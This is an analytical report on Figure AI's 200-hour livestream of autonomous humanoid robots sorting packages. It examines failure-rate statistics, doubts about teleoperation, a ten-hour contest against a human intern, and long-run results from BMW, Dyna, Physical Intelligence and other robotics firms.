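If a robot develops a fault every 20 hours on average and needs two hours of repair, a station with no spare would stop every 20 hours on average. With one spare, the replacement starts work when the first robot leaves, and the station stops only if the replacement also fails during the two-hour repair. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−2/20), or about 9.5 per cent, so the station would run for an average of 20 / 0.095, or about 210 hours, between stops. A second spare would lengthen this to thousands of hours.

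All these numbers are invented and leave out charging and failed handoffs, but the size of the effect is realistic. A team with one spare would have about a 39 per cent chance of running for 200 hours without a stop, although its robots would suffer around ten faults in that time. The station can therefore keep running even when its robots often need repairs. Fox News says businesses will still want to know, among other things, how often the robots fail and how much maintenance they need.

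Spares help much less when the robots share a weakness. Robots that run the same policy will tend to get stuck on the same tangle of bags, so a replacement may do no better. A jammed conveyor or a power cut would stop them all. The calculation assumes that faults are independent, which is reasonable for a worn finger joint but doubtful for a software bug.

### One task in one place

The rule of three also assumes that future hours will resemble those of the test. The bound therefore applies only to this task at Figure's own station, with its loop of packages, and another site would have its own failure rate. Fox News points out that in a working warehouse belts jam, labels turn up in odd places and people walk through the area. Any of these could create situations that never arose during the stream.

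Handling the same packages in a loop for 200 hours is a fair test of the motors, because a motor does about as much work on a package it has lifted before as on a new one. It is a weaker test of the vision system, because seeing the same red bag for the thousandth time reveals little about how the robot would handle a bag it had never seen.

The run was also short compared with the working life of a machine. The Rundown Robotics names five robots. If they shared the 200 hours equally, each sorted for only 40 hours, about one working week for a person. A joint that wears out after 500 hours would not have failed in that time, and the constant-rate formula would not predict its later failure.

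## Whether people controlled or helped the robots

The reliability estimates so far assume that the robots worked on their own. If people steered them, or freed them whenever they got stuck, a buyer could learn much less about the robots from the 200 hours.

### What Figure claimed

Figure wrote on X that the robots were "fully autonomous", Ticong reported. According to Glitchwire, the claim is that they ran without teleoperation, a cloud connection or a human in the loop, with all inference onboard and Helix-02 generating every action.

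Onboard inference alone would not rule out a human operator, because a robot can run its own neural network and still accept outside commands. The stronger statement that every action came from Helix-02, taken literally, rules out both human steering and scripted movements. "No cloud connection" can't mean the robots had no network at all, since they used one to call for replacements.

Adcock answered the doubters on Bloomberg Television on Friday 15 May, about 50 hours into the run. "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this," he said, according to The Star. He added that the software ran fully onboard with no remote human involvement. Some viewers had taken the robots' hand gestures as signs of a human operator. Adcock explained one of these gestures by saying that a robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns left to fetch packages.

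He also claimed almost no downtime, whereas Figure had claimed none the day before. The Star doesn't explain what the downtime was or whether a person ended it.

### The hand that went to the head

TechRadar reported that one robot appeared to touch its head during the stream, and that some viewers took this as a sign that a remote operator was wearing a virtual-reality headset. This is technically plausible because, in a common form of teleoperation, the robot copies the hand movements of an operator who sees through its cameras in a headset. If the operator reaches up to adjust the headset, the robot reaches for its own head.

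Viewers had seen something similar five months earlier. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus humanoid knocked over water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, writes that the cause was unknown, but that people online thought an operator might have been taking off a headset. They had some reason to think so, because people had apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots that served drinks and posed for photos at Tesla's robotaxi event in 2024. Tesla had not advertised this, but the voice of at least one robot told guests that a human was assisting it.

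Remote control is less of a problem when buyers know about it. 1X Technologies' home robot NEO relies partly on teleoperation, which the OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) lists as a privacy risk. Tesla kept quiet about its operators, but Figure denied having any, so if people did steer Figure's robots, the company lied.

### What a learned gesture would look like

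Figure trained the first Helix to reproduce human operators' movements, including the direction of the head, and a policy trained this way also learns the operators' habits. Humanlike gestures and head turns would therefore be normal in an autonomous robot, so they are weak evidence that a person was controlling it.

The policy is less likely to learn a headset adjustment, at least if Helix-02 trains by regression as the first Helix did. Regression averages over the recordings, so a rare movement almost disappears. If the operator's hand goes up 50 centimetres to a headset in one of every 200 recordings of the same moment, the average rises by only a quarter of a centimetre. Figure also discarded flawed recordings in 2025 and trained its operators to work alike, which would remove stray movements but preserve shared habits. If operators routinely lifted the left hand to clear the way for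 a turn, the robot would do it too.

The two explanations therefore predict different timing. A learned gesture should accompany a particular situation, such as a left turn, while an operator's headset can slip at any moment. Thousand Miles AI, in *Figure AI's 81-hour livestream*, argues along these lines that a gesture repeated in the same circumstances is evidence against teleoperation, because people vary and learned behaviour is consistent. (The blog post wrongly has the run ending at 81 hours, and it applies Adcock's explanation to head tilts, though in the interview he was talking about the left hand.)

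The argument is reasonable but goes too far, because one operator can have a very consistent habit. A run this long would have needed several operators, who would probably not share the habit exactly, so a better test is whether the gesture looks the same on every robot, by day and by night. Anyone with the recording could check this by counting left turns and raised hands, but neither Adcock nor the reporters who repeated his explanation gave such a count.

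### Speed and mistakes

The robots' speed is better evidence against continuous steering than their gestures are. In February 2025, Figure's robot took about 5 seconds per package. That was faster than the operators who had taught it, so they probably took more than 5 seconds, and on an easier set of packages. To match the 2.8 seconds of May 2026, operators would have had to work nearly twice as fast all night. Sport Mode couldn't have helped them, because software can't speed up a live movement before the operator makes it. This isn't proof, because Figure may have better teleoperation equipment now.

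The mistakes also look more like a policy's than a person's. An operator can misjudge depth through a headset, but would probably correct the reach after one or two misses, not close the hand an inch short five or six times in a row. In the Bloomberg interview, Adcock gave a goal of 90 per cent success when packages flip for barcode scanning, which implies that the robots were not there yet. A person who could see the label should do better than that. (If the figure covered every package, the robots would have misplaced at least 120 an hour, far more than most viewers noticed, so it probably covers only packages that need flipping.)

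TechRadar's reporter was not persuaded by the headset theory either, partly because Figure "has no reason to lie". That argument is weak, because Figure has investors and customers to impress. Del Rey (2025), whose Fortune article questioned Figure's account of its work at BMW, noted that the BMW agreement had made the company stand out to venture investors. But Figure did have good reason not to lie about this run. Controlling the robots remotely around the clock would have taken a team of operators, any of whom could have revealed it, and false claims to investors can lead to fraud suits.

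### What the video can rule out

A continuous stream rules out cuts. According to NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, New York University roboticist Ludovic Righetti commented on a Tesla Optimus video made up mostly of shots lasting two or three seconds. He said that if no single shot captures a whole task, the robot is usually not doing it well, and that scientific papers in his field always require uncut footage. Figure's stream meets that standard. The advance announcement and the name tags also make a selected or pre-recorded take very unlikely.

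But the video would look the same if an operator were controlling the robots from another room, or if the neural network ran on a nearby server instead of on the robots.

Occasional help is harder to rule out than constant steering. An operator might watch the video feed and take over only when a robot got stuck, or press a button to start the reset. If this took 20 seconds once an hour, it would use about half a per cent of the working time, too little to notice in the average speed or the package count. The evidence from speed and gestures doesn't rule this out, because Helix would still control the robots nearly all the time. Adcock says the resets are automatic, but viewers can't verify this.

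Such help would make the claim of full autonomy false, but a customer might not mind it, since one person could look after dozens of stations if each needed help once an hour for 20 seconds.

### Help that isn't steering

Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot demonstrates 8-hour warehouse shift* reports that viewers asked about human intervention in general as well as remote control. Adcock's most specific denial covers only remote human involvement, not involvement by people standing beside the conveyor. The Star also reports about 50 hours "without intervention", but neither it nor the other coverage defines intervention.

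| Kind of involvement | What is known about the May 2026 run | Covered by the denial of remote involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a robot | Adcock denies it, and only gestures suggest it | Yes |
| Starting a reset by remote command | Adcock says Helix starts resets itself | Yes |
| Nudging packages down the chute | One blogger thought he saw it | No |
| Picking up fallen packages | Viewers saw packages fall, but who retrieved them is unknown | No |
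| Refilling the supply | The conveyor apparently returned the packages, and any refilling is unknown | No |
| Charging | By Figure's account, robots walked to wireless chargers on their own | No |
| Repair | Figure says faulty robots walk off for maintenance, but it has reported no repairs from the run | No |
| Watching for safety | Unknown | Only if done remotely |
| Attaching name tags | Figure did this during the run | No |

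The name tags are the only case where people certainly handled the robots. Timm wrote that the CEO had put them on. Attaching a tag doesn't help a robot sort, so it's fair not to count it as an intervention. But it means people could approach the robots during the test, and "no intervention" didn't mean that nobody touched them.

Nudging packages matters more than picking up fallen ones, because it would help the robots in the situations that a long run is supposed to test. Picking up fallen packages is more ordinary. Amazon's robot arms also need a person when a package falls off the belt, and a warehouse would budget for this work.

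Somebody probably watched for safety too, since it would be careless to let 61-kilogram machines walk around an occupied building with nobody able to stop them. A person who only watches doesn't make a robot less autonomous. But if that person can also restart a robot or send it for maintenance, the job includes helping, and a log would have to separate the help from the watching.

### What a viewer should ask

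The stream prompted more general advice on how to watch such demonstrations. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, published in June 2026, quotes Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher and cofounder of Agility Robotics. Hurst warns that people who see a humanlike robot dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can, and says that many startups "prey on that" to raise money. Agility competes with Figure for customers, so Hurst has an interest in making rivals' videos look less impressive. His warning is still sound, and it may also apply to the sceptics. The robot looks like a person who could be wearing a headset, which is partly why its raised hand suggests one.

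The same article has a more practical set of questions from Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate at Purdue University. They give Figure's stream a mixed result:

- **Does the company explicitly say that the robot is fully autonomous?** Figure does. Patel advises heavy scepticism when a company does not, but this question can't settle a case where the statement itself is in dispute.
- **Is the environment new to the robot?** No. The robots worked on Figure's own premises, at a task for which they had trained on site.
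- **Does the video play at normal speed?** Almost certainly. Companies often speed up robot videos, but a live stream can't run ahead of the clock for days.

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ars Technica that the real measure is large-scale, quantitative evaluation in real environments. Levine also has a commercial interest because he cofounded the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Such an evaluation would have to record human help as carefully as the packages sorted, since a success rate means little if someone helps the robot recover between attempts.

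### Checks that would settle it

Ticong points out that the demonstration came from Figure and not from an independent audit. An audit would not be difficult.

Network logs would show whether a person was continuously steering a robot. The first Helix controlled a robot by setting 35 numbers 200 times a second. If an operator's commands had the same form, at four bytes per number, the robot would receive about 100 megabytes an hour. A request for a replacement needs perhaps a kilobyte. An auditor would need to measure incoming traffic, because a Figure 03 may upload large recordings even when nobody is steering it. A remote reset is harder to find because the command could be as small as any other message, so the auditor would also have to read the messages.

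Cutting the connection would be a simpler test. A robot that can work for three or four hours on a charge should be able to sort packages for an hour with every radio link blocked. If it kept its usual pace and recovered from its usual mistakes, it would be hard to doubt that inference ran onboard and that nobody helped remotely during that hour. The network could come back on for the next handoff.

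An inspector on site could see what the camera missed, such as the top of the chute, the floor around the belt and the maintenance area, but the visit would have to be long. By the rule of three, an inspector who saw no help in eight hours could conclude only that people stepped in fewer than about nine times a day. To support a claim of less than once a day, an inspector or cameras covering the whole area would have to record three days without help. Thousand Miles AI suggests publishing a timestamped log of interventions, a definition of what counts as one, and any periods that Figure left out of the running time.

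A customer's own record of interventions would be the most useful evidence. Humanoid.guide notes that a central question in warehouse trials is whether a robot can keep working without frequent correction or resets off camera. Figure had a target for interventions at BMW, so it already knows how to count them. A customer has good reason to keep its own count, because its employees have to leave their work whenever a robot needs help.

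## From the second day to 200 hours, and the contest with a human sorter

Without a log of interventions, outsiders have to judge the rest of the run mostly from its totals of hours and packages. On Friday 15 May the robots passed 50 hours and 63,000 packages, and Figure now aimed to run them until they failed, according to Traders Union's *Brett Adcock*. The company ended the run on 21 May, after 200 hours and 249,560 packages, without having reported a failure. (Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* dates the run from 14 to 22 May, presumably because Korea is 16 hours ahead of California.)

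### A steady pace for eight days

| Hours | Packages reported | Packages per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | more than 63,000 | 1,260 | Traders Union |
| About 72 | 88,000 | 1,222 | OODA Loop |
| 81 | 101,391 | 1,252 | The Machine Herald |
| More than 110 | more than 140,000 | 1,273 | The Rundown Robotics |
| 200 | 249,560 | 1,248 | heise online |

Over the whole run, the robots took 720,000 seconds to handle 249,560 packages, or about 2.9 seconds each, including the handoffs, the resets and any stops. That is slightly slower than the 2.8 seconds of the first 26 hours, but the difference may come from rounding the hours. If "about 26 hours" was really 26 and a half, the early pace was almost exactly the same as the overall average.

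One outlet reported only 149,000 packages for the 200 hours, which would average 4.8 seconds per package. The robots had already sorted more than 140,000 shortly after hour 110, so the figure is probably a count from around hour 119 mistaken for the 200-hour total.

The two exact counts in the table allow a rough check of whether worn joints or hot motors slowed the robots down. The robots averaged 1,252 packages an hour up to hour 81 and 1,245 after it. The drop is only about half a per cent, and it could disappear if the count of 101,391 came a few minutes after the 81-hour mark.

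As in the first 26 hours, the totals can't show short stops. If the robots had kept their earlier pace and lost the whole half per cent to stops, the stops would add up to about 38 minutes in 119 hours.

### The robots behind the total

Heise online reports that three robots, named Bob, Jim and Rose, did the 200 hours. The names on the first day were Bob, Frank and Gary. If both lists are right and the name tags stayed on the same machines, two of the three original robots had been replaced by the end.

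That would explain why The Rundown Robotics gave five names while other outlets kept writing about three robots. Three may have been working at any one time, with others brought in as replacements. Figure may have swapped robots because of faults, for inspection, or to show more of them on camera.

The steady pace is also limited evidence about wear, because the robots took turns and some were replaced. Even a robot that stayed throughout and took a third of the turns sorted for only about 67 hours.

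### Stopping before anything broke

Figure had said it would run the robots until they failed, but it stopped at a round number, 200 hours. Stopping early doesn't make the result less impressive, since the station still lasted at least that long. But running to failure would have shown what fails first and whether a spare robot could cover for it.

It also remains unclear whether the station stopped on the night of 17 May, when the price of a bet on 200 hours without a failure collapsed. On 19 May, a new bet opened on whether the robots would avoid a failure from then until 10 p.m. Eastern time on 21 May. Polymarket's *Will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure Through May 21* (2026) counted a two-minute gap as a failure, as the first bet had. A new bet makes sense if traders regarded the first as decided, but it could also have opened because the first was about to expire.

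The background text for the new bet is poor evidence that the sorting never stopped. It describes 167 consecutive hours of sorting, but it also wrongly calls Helix-02 a large language model. Traders put the chance of reaching the deadline without a failure at 83 per cent, though only about $3,000 had been traded.

### One person against a relay of robots

On the fifth day, Figure added a contest in which an intern named Aime would sort packages against the robots for ten hours, live on the stream. "We got bored," Adcock wrote in a post that ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reproduces. Imperatrice's *« C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera »* (2026) dates the contest to 17 May, the day the betting price collapsed. Setting up or clearing away the contest might have held up the counter for two minutes, but this is a guess.

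Both sides did the same sorting job, and Aime won narrowly:

| | Packages in ten hours | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|
| Aime | 12,924 | 2.79 |
| Figure 03 robots | 12,732 | 2.83 |

The margin was 192 packages, or 1.5 per cent. The robots did a little better than usual. At their average pace for the whole run, they would have sorted about 12,480 packages and lost by nearly 450.

Aime competed against a team of robots, though many headlines described a man against a single robot. ForkLog reported that one robot replaced another after about an hour, and that the next change came more than three hours later. The first robot may already have been working for some time when the contest began.

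The second turn helps explain why the robots changed places every hour on the first day. A robot that can sort at this speed for more than three hours doesn't have to stop after one to recharge or cool down, so the hourly turns were probably a choice, at least if the room was about as warm on both days.

### How much the breaks mattered

Aime's 2.79 seconds is an average over the full ten hours, including his time away from the belt. Digital Today reports that the robots briefly took the lead during his breaks, which included legally required rest periods and bathroom visits. He then overtook them again.

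Neither Digital Today nor ForkLog gives the length of the breaks, but California law sets a minimum. An employee who works more than five hours gets at least 30 minutes for a meal, plus ten minutes of rest for every four hours of work or major part of that. For a ten-hour shift, that comes to one meal and two rests, or 50 minutes. Bathroom visits or a longer lunch may have added to this.

| Total time on breaks | Aime's seconds per package while working | Packages per working hour |
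|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1,292 |
| 30 minutes | 2.65 | 1,360 |
| 50 minutes | 2.55 | 1,410 |
| 80 minutes | 2.41 | 1,491 |

Aime took 50 minutes of breaks but worked about 11 per cent faster than the robots while he was at the belt. At that pace he handled about 235 packages every ten minutes, which is more than his winning margin, so the robots would have won if he had taken one more ten-minute break.

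Different rules could just as easily have favoured Aime. The robots relieved one another, so a second person could have stepped in whenever he took a break. Sorting continuously at 2.55 seconds per package, the two of them would have sorted about 14,100 packages, nearly 1,400 more than the robots.

Adcock argued in the robots' favor that they can keep working for long periods without rest. This matters to a company with only one worker, but a parcel plant already covers the day with shifts. Three people each working eight hours at Aime's overall average would sort about 31,000 packages a day, compared with about 30,600 for the robots at their contest pace.

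The stronger argument for the robots is that people can't work like this every day. "If I had done 30 more minutes, I would have quit," Aime said afterwards, according to Digital Today. He slowed down as he tired, even with an audience and an opponent to spur him on. The Postal Service's averages come from ordinary shifts, and on its older five-station machine people took 4.3 seconds per package. It is fairer to compare the robots' 2.9 seconds over 200 hours with those averages than with one person's best day, although the postal workers had a somewhat different task and handled real mail.

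The contest also involved only one intern, who may have been unusually quick, or slower than someone who sorts packages for a living. Figure employed him and organized the contest, so the test was hardly neutral. But the robots lost, so any bias in their favor was not enough to make them win.

### Errors didn't affect the score

The scores Adcock posted gave the number of packages and the seconds per package, but no error rate. Neither ForkLog nor heise online mentions a penalty for placing a package the wrong way, so accuracy probably didn't count, even though the task was to put the barcode face down.

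This could easily matter more than Aime's 192-package lead. Suppose he placed 99 per cent of his packages correctly and the robots 95 per cent. He would have placed about 12,795 correctly to the robots' 12,095, a lead of 700. The robots would have placed more packages correctly only if Aime's error rate had been at least about 1.5 percentage points higher than theirs.

Viewers had noticed the robots leaving labels sideways and knocking packages off the belt, so a count of correct placements would probably have favoured Aime. But someone racing a machine for ten hours may get careless, and nobody seems to have published a count of his mistakes. Anyone with the recording could count the mistakes on both sides.

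### The forearm

As far as anyone has reliably reported, Aime did not break his arm. The claim that he did comes from Live in the Future, which took Adcock's post announcing the result literally. The post said that Aime's left forearm was "basically broken" and ended the sentence with a laughing emoji.

The more careful accounts describe milder injuries. ForkLog mentions calloused hands and a sore left forearm, and Digital Today lists blistered fingers and pain in the left arm and lower back. Neither mentions a fracture or medical treatment.

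The robots worked for about 90 to 100 more hours after the contest. Live in the Future also says, incorrectly, that they worked for another 190 hours, which would put the contest on the first day.

### Adcock's forecast

"This is the last time a human will ever win," Adcock wrote. On speed alone, the forecast is plausible for this task. The robots would need to be only 1.5 per cent faster to beat Aime under the same rules. They would have to cut their time per package by about 10 per cent to match his pace while he was working, assuming he took 50 minutes of breaks. Figure's robots cut that time by about 30 per cent between June 2025 and the contest.

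"Ever" is a much bigger claim, because it covers experienced sorters, fresh teams and packages that the robots haven't trained on. It also depends on the robots getting faster. Their pace hardly changed during the eight-day run, as one would expect from a policy that learns only when engineers retrain it. Faster robots could still lose a contest that counted errors, since the 2025 tests did not settle whether working faster makes them less accurate.

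Figure does not appear to have held a rematch or another public sorting run of this length by early December 2026. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) summarizes a long list of company news that Adcock shared on 6 November. The list included the 1,000th Figure 03, a finished design for the next robot (Figure 04) and a new control model that Adcock called "baby AGI", but no new sorting result.

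Figure's new hand, one item on the list, could help with sorting. It can track its fingertips to within millimetres, and in May the robots sometimes closed their hands an inch short of a package. Better tracking would fix these misses if they came from errors in locating the fingers, but errors in locating the package would require improvements to the cameras and the policy.

Figure seems to have shifted its attention to the home. According to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026), the company planned to pay people a billion dollars in a year to film themselves doing chores. These films may make a robot more adaptable, but they don't show whether it can now sort a package in less than 2.79 seconds.

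## Factory shifts at BMW and long runs by other robots

Figure's robots had worked far more than 200 hours in a customer's factory before the livestream. In 2025 Figure 02 loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for cars that BMW later sold. A badly placed part couldn't come round again on a loop, and BMW's staff could see how often the robot needed help.

### Loading sheet metal in Spartanburg

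Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published in November 2025, reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. In the BMW press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka confirms the number of cars but puts the deployment at ten months.

The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in place while industrial arms weld them. A person normally does this job, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. The robot had about two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its intended position. The job also required walking, which package sorting hardly does. Figure estimates that the robot walked more than 200 miles (320 kilometres),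 or about 11 metres per car.

Figure set three targets:

- a full cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load the parts once the fixture's door had opened;
- all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99 per cent of the cycles in a shift;
- no interventions during a shift, where an intervention meant that a person had to pause or reset the robot.

Figure published no results against any of them. It must have had the data, since it wrote that "every intervention logged" had shaped the design of the next robot. That remark also implies that there were some interventions. Figure had clearly defined an intervention in 2025, which makes it harder to excuse the company for not defining "failure" in May 2026.

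The accuracy target was much higher than any accuracy Figure has reported for package sorting. To load all three parts correctly 99 per cent of the time, the robot had to place each part correctly about 99.7 per cent of the time. The best sorting policy of June 2025 placed 94.4 per cent of barcodes correctly.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages roughly 150 seconds per cycle, compared with a target of 84. At the target speed, the same work would have taken 700 hours.

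The totals don't show whether the robot kept up with the line, because the 1,250 hours may include practice and time spent waiting while the line was stopped. A list of cycle times would have shown how fast it worked.

The target of zero interventions was also hard to meet. The totals imply about 240 cycles in a ten-hour shift. The robot would have to complete 99.7 per cent of its cycles without help for half of all shifts to pass without an intervention. If it failed to load the parts in 1 per cent of cycles and each failure needed a person, it would meet the accuracy target almost exactly but still need help two or three times a shift.

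### How large the deployment was

For the first few months, the robot didn't help build cars. In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. BMW spokesman Steve Wilson told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at a time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours.

The robot moved into live production in March. According to the April article, it was still one robot doing one job. BMW declined to comment on the difference between its account and Adcock's, and Figure did not respond to the magazine's questions.

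A video that Adcock posted around that time showed a second Figure robot standing idle beside the one at work. Fortune wondered whether it was waiting to take over when the first ran out of charge or was only there for show. Figure 02 probably couldn't work for ten hours on one charge, so the shift would have needed either a second robot or breaks for charging. Wilson would not say whether BMW had several robots taking turns.

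Figure's later report partly resolves the doubts. Loading 90,000 parts on a working line is a real deployment, and BMW confirms the number of cars. But the report cites "six months of daily runtime", which suggests that regular production work filled only a little over half of the 11 months. Six months of ten-hour weekday shifts come to about 1,300 hours, close to the published total.

In February 2025 Adcock described a fleet as already in use, but BMW says this had not happened yet. That is a reason to read his other statements closely. His May 2026 claim that Figure's robots already finished eight-hour shifts every day may also have been premature.

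### What broke

The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02's hardware. It had three joints in a small space, so heat from their motors could not easily escape. It also contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, with cables that moved as the wrist turned.

This layout had several weak points. If the board failed, the wrist could lose its connection to the computer even though its motors still worked. The board sat in one of the hottest parts of the robot, and the cable bent with every movement, so it would eventually wear out.

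For Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer. This leaves fewer parts to fail and fewer electronics to cool, and a fault in one controller shouldn't cut off the others.

Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number. If there were three forearm failures in 1,250 hours, or one every 417 hours on average, a 200-hour run with the same forearm would have about a 62 per cent chance of no forearm failures. The livestream therefore can't show that the redesign worked, because even the old forearm might have lasted that long. BMW's factory was the better test of wear because faults had more than six times as long to appear.

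### Figure 03's job at BMW

Figure 03 started a different job at the same plant in June 2026. The job, called sequencing, involves putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reported the move on 26 June.

Parts arrive unsorted in large containers. The robot picks them out and places each one in the correct slot of a trolley. The trolley then goes to a collection point, and an automated tugger train or a transport robot takes it from there to the assembly workers. When a car reaches them, the right part is next in the trolley.

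Sequencing can go wrong in more ways than package sorting. For example, a part placed in the wrong slot could end up beside the wrong car. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* says the robot also has to handle thin-walled parts with both hands while moving its feet, then pull a heavy metal cart on caster wheels. These tasks use Helix-02's whole-body control far more than standing at a conveyor does.

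The announcements differ on how far the work had progressed. Boeriu's article says BMW "deploys" the robot, Torka's press release says it "will now start", and Figure calls the event a "first demonstration". Figure's wording is the most modest and probably the most accurate, and it fits BMW's later statement that only one of the four robots in Figure's video had done the work.

Neither company's announcement gives any hours, parts per hour or error rates for Figure 03, and no such numbers seem to have been published since. The most informative update came in August, when Ulrich Wieland, the plant's head of logistics, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans". Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) repeats the remark and adds that Wieland said development was moving quickly.

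Three months earlier, the same type of robot had come within 1.5 per cent of a person's output in the sorting contest. The two results are compatible because Figure had worked on package sorting since early 2025 and could arrange the station to suit its robots. The BMW job was new and involved walking, two-handed work and parts that BMW chose. A robot's speed at one job is therefore a poor guide to its speed at another, even with the same body and control model.

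### Long runs that came with an error rate

Other companies have published error rates for their long runs, though their robots worked more slowly than Figure's. In spring 2025, Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up, had a pair of fixed robot arms fold napkins for 24 hours. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes the arms taking a napkin from a stack, folding it four times and putting it in a bin. Dyna explained that taking exactly one napkin is difficult because they cling together, and that the robot has to recover when it picks up several (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

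Dyna claimed a 99.4 per cent success rate at 60 per cent of human speed, with no human intervention, in an announcement carried by RoboticsTomorrow (2025). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports more than 700 napkins, while a post by one of Dyna's founders, reproduced by SuperX, gives more than 850. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums.

The arms spent about 102 seconds on each of the 850 napkins and failed about five times. With a sample this small, five failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. Dyna's claim that the arms worked at 60 per cent of human speed is harder to reconcile with these numbers, because it implies that a person would need about a minute to fold a napkin, which seems slow. Dyna may have measured the 60 per cent over a faster stretch, or the restaurant's folding standard may have been demanding.

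The napkin run also shows why hours alone are a poor way to compare robots. In 24 hours, Dyna's arms handled about 850 napkins, while Figure's robots handled about 30,600 packages. If neither needed help, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the chance of needing it was below about 1 in 280 per napkin and 1 in 10,000 per package. But each napkin took several precise steps, and Dyna counted its mistakes.

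Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops control models for many kinds of robot, reported a set of long runs in November 2025. Its model π*0.6 made espresso drinks, folded laundry in a home it had not seen, and assembled boxes for a chocolate factory. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the training method in *π*0.6*. It addresses a weakness of learning only from demonstrations.

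A robot that only copies people sooner or later makes a small mistake that they didn't make, such as gripping a coffee handle at a slightly wrong angle. This puts it in a situation missing from its recordings, where it is more likely to make a larger mistake. Physical Intelligence therefore let its robots attempt the task and trained them on what happened:

1. The robot works through the task while people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert takes over by teleoperation and shows how to correct a mistake.
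2. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain before the task is complete.
3. The control model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a label on each movement that records whether it helped.
4. At work, the model receives the "good" label as an input and produces the kind of movement that went with it.

The label depends on the advantage. Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50 and the movement counts as good. If the estimate had fallen only to 380, the advantage would be −30. This gives the robot useful feedback when it grips badly, long before the failed attempt ends.

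Training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of successful espressos per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It could also help robots get past the limit Figure reached with Sport Mode, which sped up a person's movements without checking whether they still worked, because a robot can try a faster movement and keep it only if the result is good. Figure hasn't said whether it trained the sorting policy in a similar way.

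The final success rate was above 90 per cent for most tasks. A double espresso counted as a success if it was ready within 200 seconds, without a spill or a dropped part. A box had to be finished within 600 seconds, and most box failures were timeouts. A slower but correct box might still be useful, so the error rate partly reflects the researchers' choice of time limit.

These rates come from tests separate from the long runs. The espresso run lasted 13 hours according to Amin and colleagues, but Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's own summary, reports that the robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., or 18 hours. The two figures can both be right only if the robot paused for five hours or they refer to different recordings.

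At one attempt every 200 seconds, Physical Intelligence's 13-hour run would include 234 attempts, and about 23 would fail at a failure rate of 10 per cent. Like Figure's run, it could continue all day despite such errors, but Physical Intelligence published tests that let readers estimate the number of errors.

### Robots at customers' sites

The best-documented example of how much help a robot needs at work is a full warehouse shift in early 2026. Ultra, a company that makes packing robots, used an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.6, to run a robot that packed real customer orders. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that the robot was autonomous for 96.4 per cent of the shift. A remote team stepped in when the model had trouble.

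If the percentage refers to time, people helped for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could in theory look after 27 robots, though fewer in practice because two robots may need help at once. The shift would have failed many times by the standard Figure set for itself, but Ultra's customers were paying for the work. The corrections also become training data for the next version.

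Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat, also reports that interventions per load fell by half after Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's early training. An intervention count is more useful to a buyer than a claim of full autonomy because it shows how much help the robot needs and whether that amount is falling.

heise online reports that Dyna's arms also run for up to 16 hours a day at customers' sites, including hotels and laundries. But the success rate of over 99 per cent comes from internal tests, and conditions at a hotel may be harder.

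Agility Robotics' Digit has one of the longest records of paid work among humanoids. According to Agility Robotics (2024), the logistics company GXO agreed in June 2024 to use it at a warehouse that handles clothing for Spanx, after a pilot in late 2023. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic containers used to carry goods around the site.

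The announcement opens with the claim that "the proof is in the throughput", but it gives no hourly rate, working hours, error rate or number of robots. Spread over the 73 weeks between the agreement and the announcement, 100,000 totes come to about 274 per weekday. Figure's robots handled that many packages in 13 minutes. A tote is larger and heavier than a package, and Digit had to walk with it, so the comparison is weak evidence of which robot is better. The low daily average does suggest that Digit worked short hours, worked slowly or waited a lot for totes, at least in the early months.

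A month after Figure's livestream, eight robots from the Chinese company Agibot worked at a tablet factory in Nanchang, China. They loaded, unloaded and moved material around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). They positioned items to within 1 millimetre and distinguished good products from faulty ones with a 100 per cent success rate.

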